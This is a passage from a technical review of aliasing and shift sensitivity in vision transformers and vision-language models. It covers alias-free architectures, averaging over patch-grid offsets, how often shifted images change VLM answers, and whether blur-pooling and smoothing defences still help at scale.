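Gruver and colleagues analyzed vision transformers layer by layer and found that the step that turns the image into patches contributed more error than any other layer. Its stride equals the patch width, so with patches 16 pixels wide, each channel has one value for every 16 pixels, and any wave shorter than 32 pixels can alias. A ResNet-50 ends with an even coarser grid but reaches it in five downsampling steps.

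Blur-pooling can't simply go in front of this step. To prevent aliasing, the filter would have to remove every wave shorter than 32 pixels, leaving at most seven cycles of light and dark across a 224-pixel image and very little of the detail that identifies an object.

Without a filter, the patch vectors can preserve the detail because each has many channels, but small shifts rearrange it. Suppose a thin bright line occupies the last column of a patch. After a one-pixel shift to the right, it occupies the first column of the next patch. After a 16-pixel shift, the contents of each patch move intact into the neighbouring patch, but only one in 16 × 16 = 256 two-dimensional shifts keeps patches intact. Shifman and Weiss saw a related pattern in DINOv2, where the probability of the correct label rose and fell in regular waves as the crop window slid sideways. They attribute the waves to the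 patches.

Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) show the effect of the grid more directly in *SmoothShift*. They altered images to attack vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and then shifted the altered images circularly. In one example with LLaVA-1.5, a three-pixel shift restored the correct answer, but a 14-pixel shift, the patch width of the model's image encoder, did not. Across three models, most shifts weakened the attack substantially, but accuracy dropped again at shifts of one and two patch widths. The attack depends on how the pixels line up within each patch, and shifts by whole patches preserve that arrangement.

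Position embeddings also break equivariance, but they may matter less in practice. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested a simple classifier that labels every part of an image from DINOv2's features. Shifting the image circularly and then undoing the shift in the features lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions only from 0.762 to 0.760. A shift can be undone exactly on the feature grid only if it is a whole number of patches, so this result is probably weak evidence about smaller shifts.

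### An alias-free vision transformer

Michaeli and Soudry redesigned a transformer in 2025 to remove each source of aliasing. They started from XCiT, which replaces the single patch step with a short series of smaller-stride convolutions. This allows a mild low-pass filter before each reduction in size, so the network can extract fine detail before the filters remove it. Each activation function runs on a finer grid, as in the alias-free convnet, and the network has no position embeddings.

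Attention needed a different treatment. Ordinary attention computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where Q, K and V are three weighted versions of the patch vectors and d is their length. The table QKᵀ compares every patch with every other. Shifting by a whole patch only reorders its entries. Shifting by part of a patch changes their values, and the nonlinear softmax can then create frequencies too high for the patch grid. XCiT instead computes

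V softmax(K̂ᵀQ̂/τ),

where the hats mark normalized versions and τ is a learned number. The table K̂ᵀQ̂ compares channels instead of patches. Each entry multiplies two channels at every position and adds up the products. A circular shift moves both channels together, so the sum stays the same, even for a fraction of a patch. The softmax therefore gives the same weights as before, V moves with the picture, and the output moves with it.

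The table shows ImageNet results for the 26-million-parameter version. APS keeps the strongest of the possible sampling grids. The last two columns give accuracy when an adversary chooses the worst circular shift, from either whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels or shifts of up to three pixels in half-pixel steps.

| Version of XCiT-Small | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst case, whole pixels | Worst case, half-pixel steps |
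|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| With APS | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The alias-free version loses almost no clean accuracy and gains about ten points of accuracy against an adversary. Its consistency is just under 100% because Michaeli and Soudry kept the standard GELU activation function. In a smaller version of the network, replacing GELU with polynomials raised consistency to 99.7% but lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%.

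The alias-free network also kept more of its accuracy under crop shifts than the other transformers tested, including ViT-Base, which has more than three times as many parameters. The plain ViT lost the most accuracy.

Training took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 hours for the ordinary network and 98 with APS. Most of the extra time is spent converting feature maps to frequencies and back. A sevenfold increase is tolerable for a small network but would be a serious obstacle for a model that already takes months to train.

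It is less clear whether invariance makes the features more useful. When Michaeli and Soudry fine-tuned the ImageNet networks on three smaller datasets, the alias-free version was 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate than the ordinary one on all three. When they trained both networks from scratch on those datasets, the alias-free version was 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate.

### Averaging over patch grids

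For a model that is too expensive to retrain, Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, proposes running it several times with the patch grid in different places. The standard version uses four offsets: no shift, half a patch sideways, half a patch down, and both. It moves each output back into line with the original picture and averages the results:

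z̄(p) = (z₁(p) + z₂(p) + z₃(p) + z₄(p)) / 4,

where zᵢ(p) is the aligned output at pixel p for offset i.

Ercan tested the method on tasks that need an output at every location, where the position of the grid should matter most. DINOv2 improved more than its successor, DINOv3, on both tasks. On ADE20K, a dataset for labelling every pixel, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.8% to 45.2% with DINOv2 and from 48.8% to 49.6% with DINOv3. Accuracy in matching points between two pictures of the same scene rose from 24.4% to 28.2% with DINOv2 and from 39.0% to 40.0% with DINOv3.

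Averaging several predictions usually helps whatever the reason they differ, so Ercan compared the four offsets with other sets of shifts. These are results for DINOv3 on Cityscapes street scenes:

| Method | Runs per image | Region overlap | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | 52.90% | 21 ms |
| Random shifts smaller than a patch | 4 | 53.00% | 84 ms |
| Whole-pixel shifts | 4 | 53.22% | 83 ms |
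| Four grid offsets | 4 | 53.53% | 88 ms |
| Sixteen grid offsets | 16 | 53.58% | 347 ms |

Ordinary whole-pixel shifts produce half of the 0.63-point gain, so evenly spaced offsets add only about 0.3 points. That is a small improvement for quadrupling the running time.

The averaging must come late in the network. Ercan tried averaging the patch vectors before the attention layers, which takes only one run of the transformer, but DINOv3's overlap in a related Cityscapes test dropped from 51.9% to 44.5%. Averaging this early blurs the input to layers trained on sharp patches.

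The study doesn't test image classification or measure how often predictions flip. Still, its small gains indicate that the position of the patch grid has little effect on a modern transformer's average accuracy, even when it changes individual predictions.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models combine a language model with an image encoder, which is often trained on a very large dataset. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images circularly by 4 to 16 pixels to the left or right and checked whether the model's answer to a question changed. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) used the same shifts but tested newer models on a different set of questions, so only figures from the same study are directly comparable.

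| Model | Study | Answers changed, all shifts | Images with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Rosenfeld | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Rosenfeld | 8% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rosenfeld | 6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Rosenfeld | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rosenfeld | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Wani | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Wani | 9.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Wani | 14.5% | 35.5% |

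Rosenfeld and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on only 560 images, and both models were several generations old by late 2026. The table shows that training at the scale of those models did not remove the sensitivity, but it does not show how the latest models behave.

Some of the changes may be legitimate, because a circular shift can move an object from one edge of the picture to the other, which matters for questions about position. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shifts affected 26% of images for location questions, but also 31% for counting questions. Counting shouldn't depend on a small shift unless the edge cuts through an object.

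Shifting images changes many of the models' answers but lowers their accuracy only slightly. Across 27,944 shifted images, Qwen3-VL-2B went from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times, a net loss of about 0.3 percentage points that an ordinary accuracy test would hardly register. This instability matters more when someone relies on a single answer, and it can also be a sign that the answer may be wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 88% accurate on the questions it answered the same way under every visual change, compared with 79% overall.

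Wani and colleagues conclude that robustness does not improve with model size. Gemma-3-12B answers more questions correctly than Gemma-3-4B but is less stable under every change they tried. The pattern is less regular for Qwen3-VL, where at least one change of any type altered the answer for 38% of images with the 2-billion-parameter model, 48% with the 4-billion and 40% with the 8-billion.

This seems to contradict the finding that larger image classifiers are more equivariant. One possible explanation is that much of the extra size of a larger vision-language model is in the language model instead of the image encoder. The scoring method may also contribute. Wani and colleagues compare the probabilities of fixed answer options, and their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was only 44% accurate by this method, well below the smaller versions. When the probabilities of the options are close,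 small changes in the picture can easily change which option ranks highest.

### Do blur-pooling and fixed front ends still help at scale?

The best-known use of blur-pooling in a model trained on a very large dataset is in CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes ResNet and vision transformer image encoders, and the ResNets use blur-pooling with a filter two pixels wide. These ResNets also have the average-pooled shortcuts from *Bag of Tricks* and an attention layer in place of global average pooling, so their scores can't isolate the effect of the blur filter.

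In the main controlled experiments on blur-pooling and V1 front ends, the networks were trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets. This is true of the filtered networks of Zhang and of Vasconcelos and colleagues, and of Piper and colleagues' models of the retina and V1. Any benefit at web scale therefore has to be extrapolated from these results. A direct test would train the same large network twice on a web-scale dataset, once with the fixed component and once without.

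DINOv2 and the vision-language models remain sensitive to small shifts, so a fixed component could still improve their stability. Crop selection, a fixed step applied before a trained network, removed about four fifths of DINOv2's worst-case label changes under one-pixel shifts. Building anti-aliasing into a large network would therefore probably help too. In most transformers, this would require redesigning the patch step, because they have few later subsampling layers to filter.

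The case is weaker for corrupted images. Data augmentation removed most of the EVNet's advantage on a ResNet-50, and larger training sets may do the same. In a test by Wani and colleagues on 100 images, Gaussian blur changed 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, JPEG compression 7.4%, motion blur 4.3% and Gaussian noise only 2.9%. The strengths of these corruptions aren't directly comparable, but the order is unpromising for V1 front ends, which help most with noise.

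Fixed smoothing can also protect a large model against attacks that weren't designed to counter it. Chen and colleagues smoothed each image and then shifted, rotated or rescaled it before passing it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, without retraining the model. On a standard set of questions about photographs, accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255 per pixel rose from 30.3% to 69.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76.4% to 75.7%. On questions that require reading text in the picture, clean accuracy fell more, from 48.6% to 45.8%, perhaps because smoothing blurs the letters.

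The attacker in those tests had full access to the model but ignored the defence. Chen and colleagues report that some benefit remains when the attacker accounts for the defence. Earlier work on fixed filters gives reason for caution, because the gap-junction filter's protection disappeared once attackers could compute gradients through it.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) blurred the input for another purpose, to try to make models' mistakes more like those people make. It applied a fixed blur to each image, or shrank and re-enlarged it, before passing the image to CLIP models trained on two billion captioned images. A model's mistakes can become more human-like without becoming less frequent on corrupted images.
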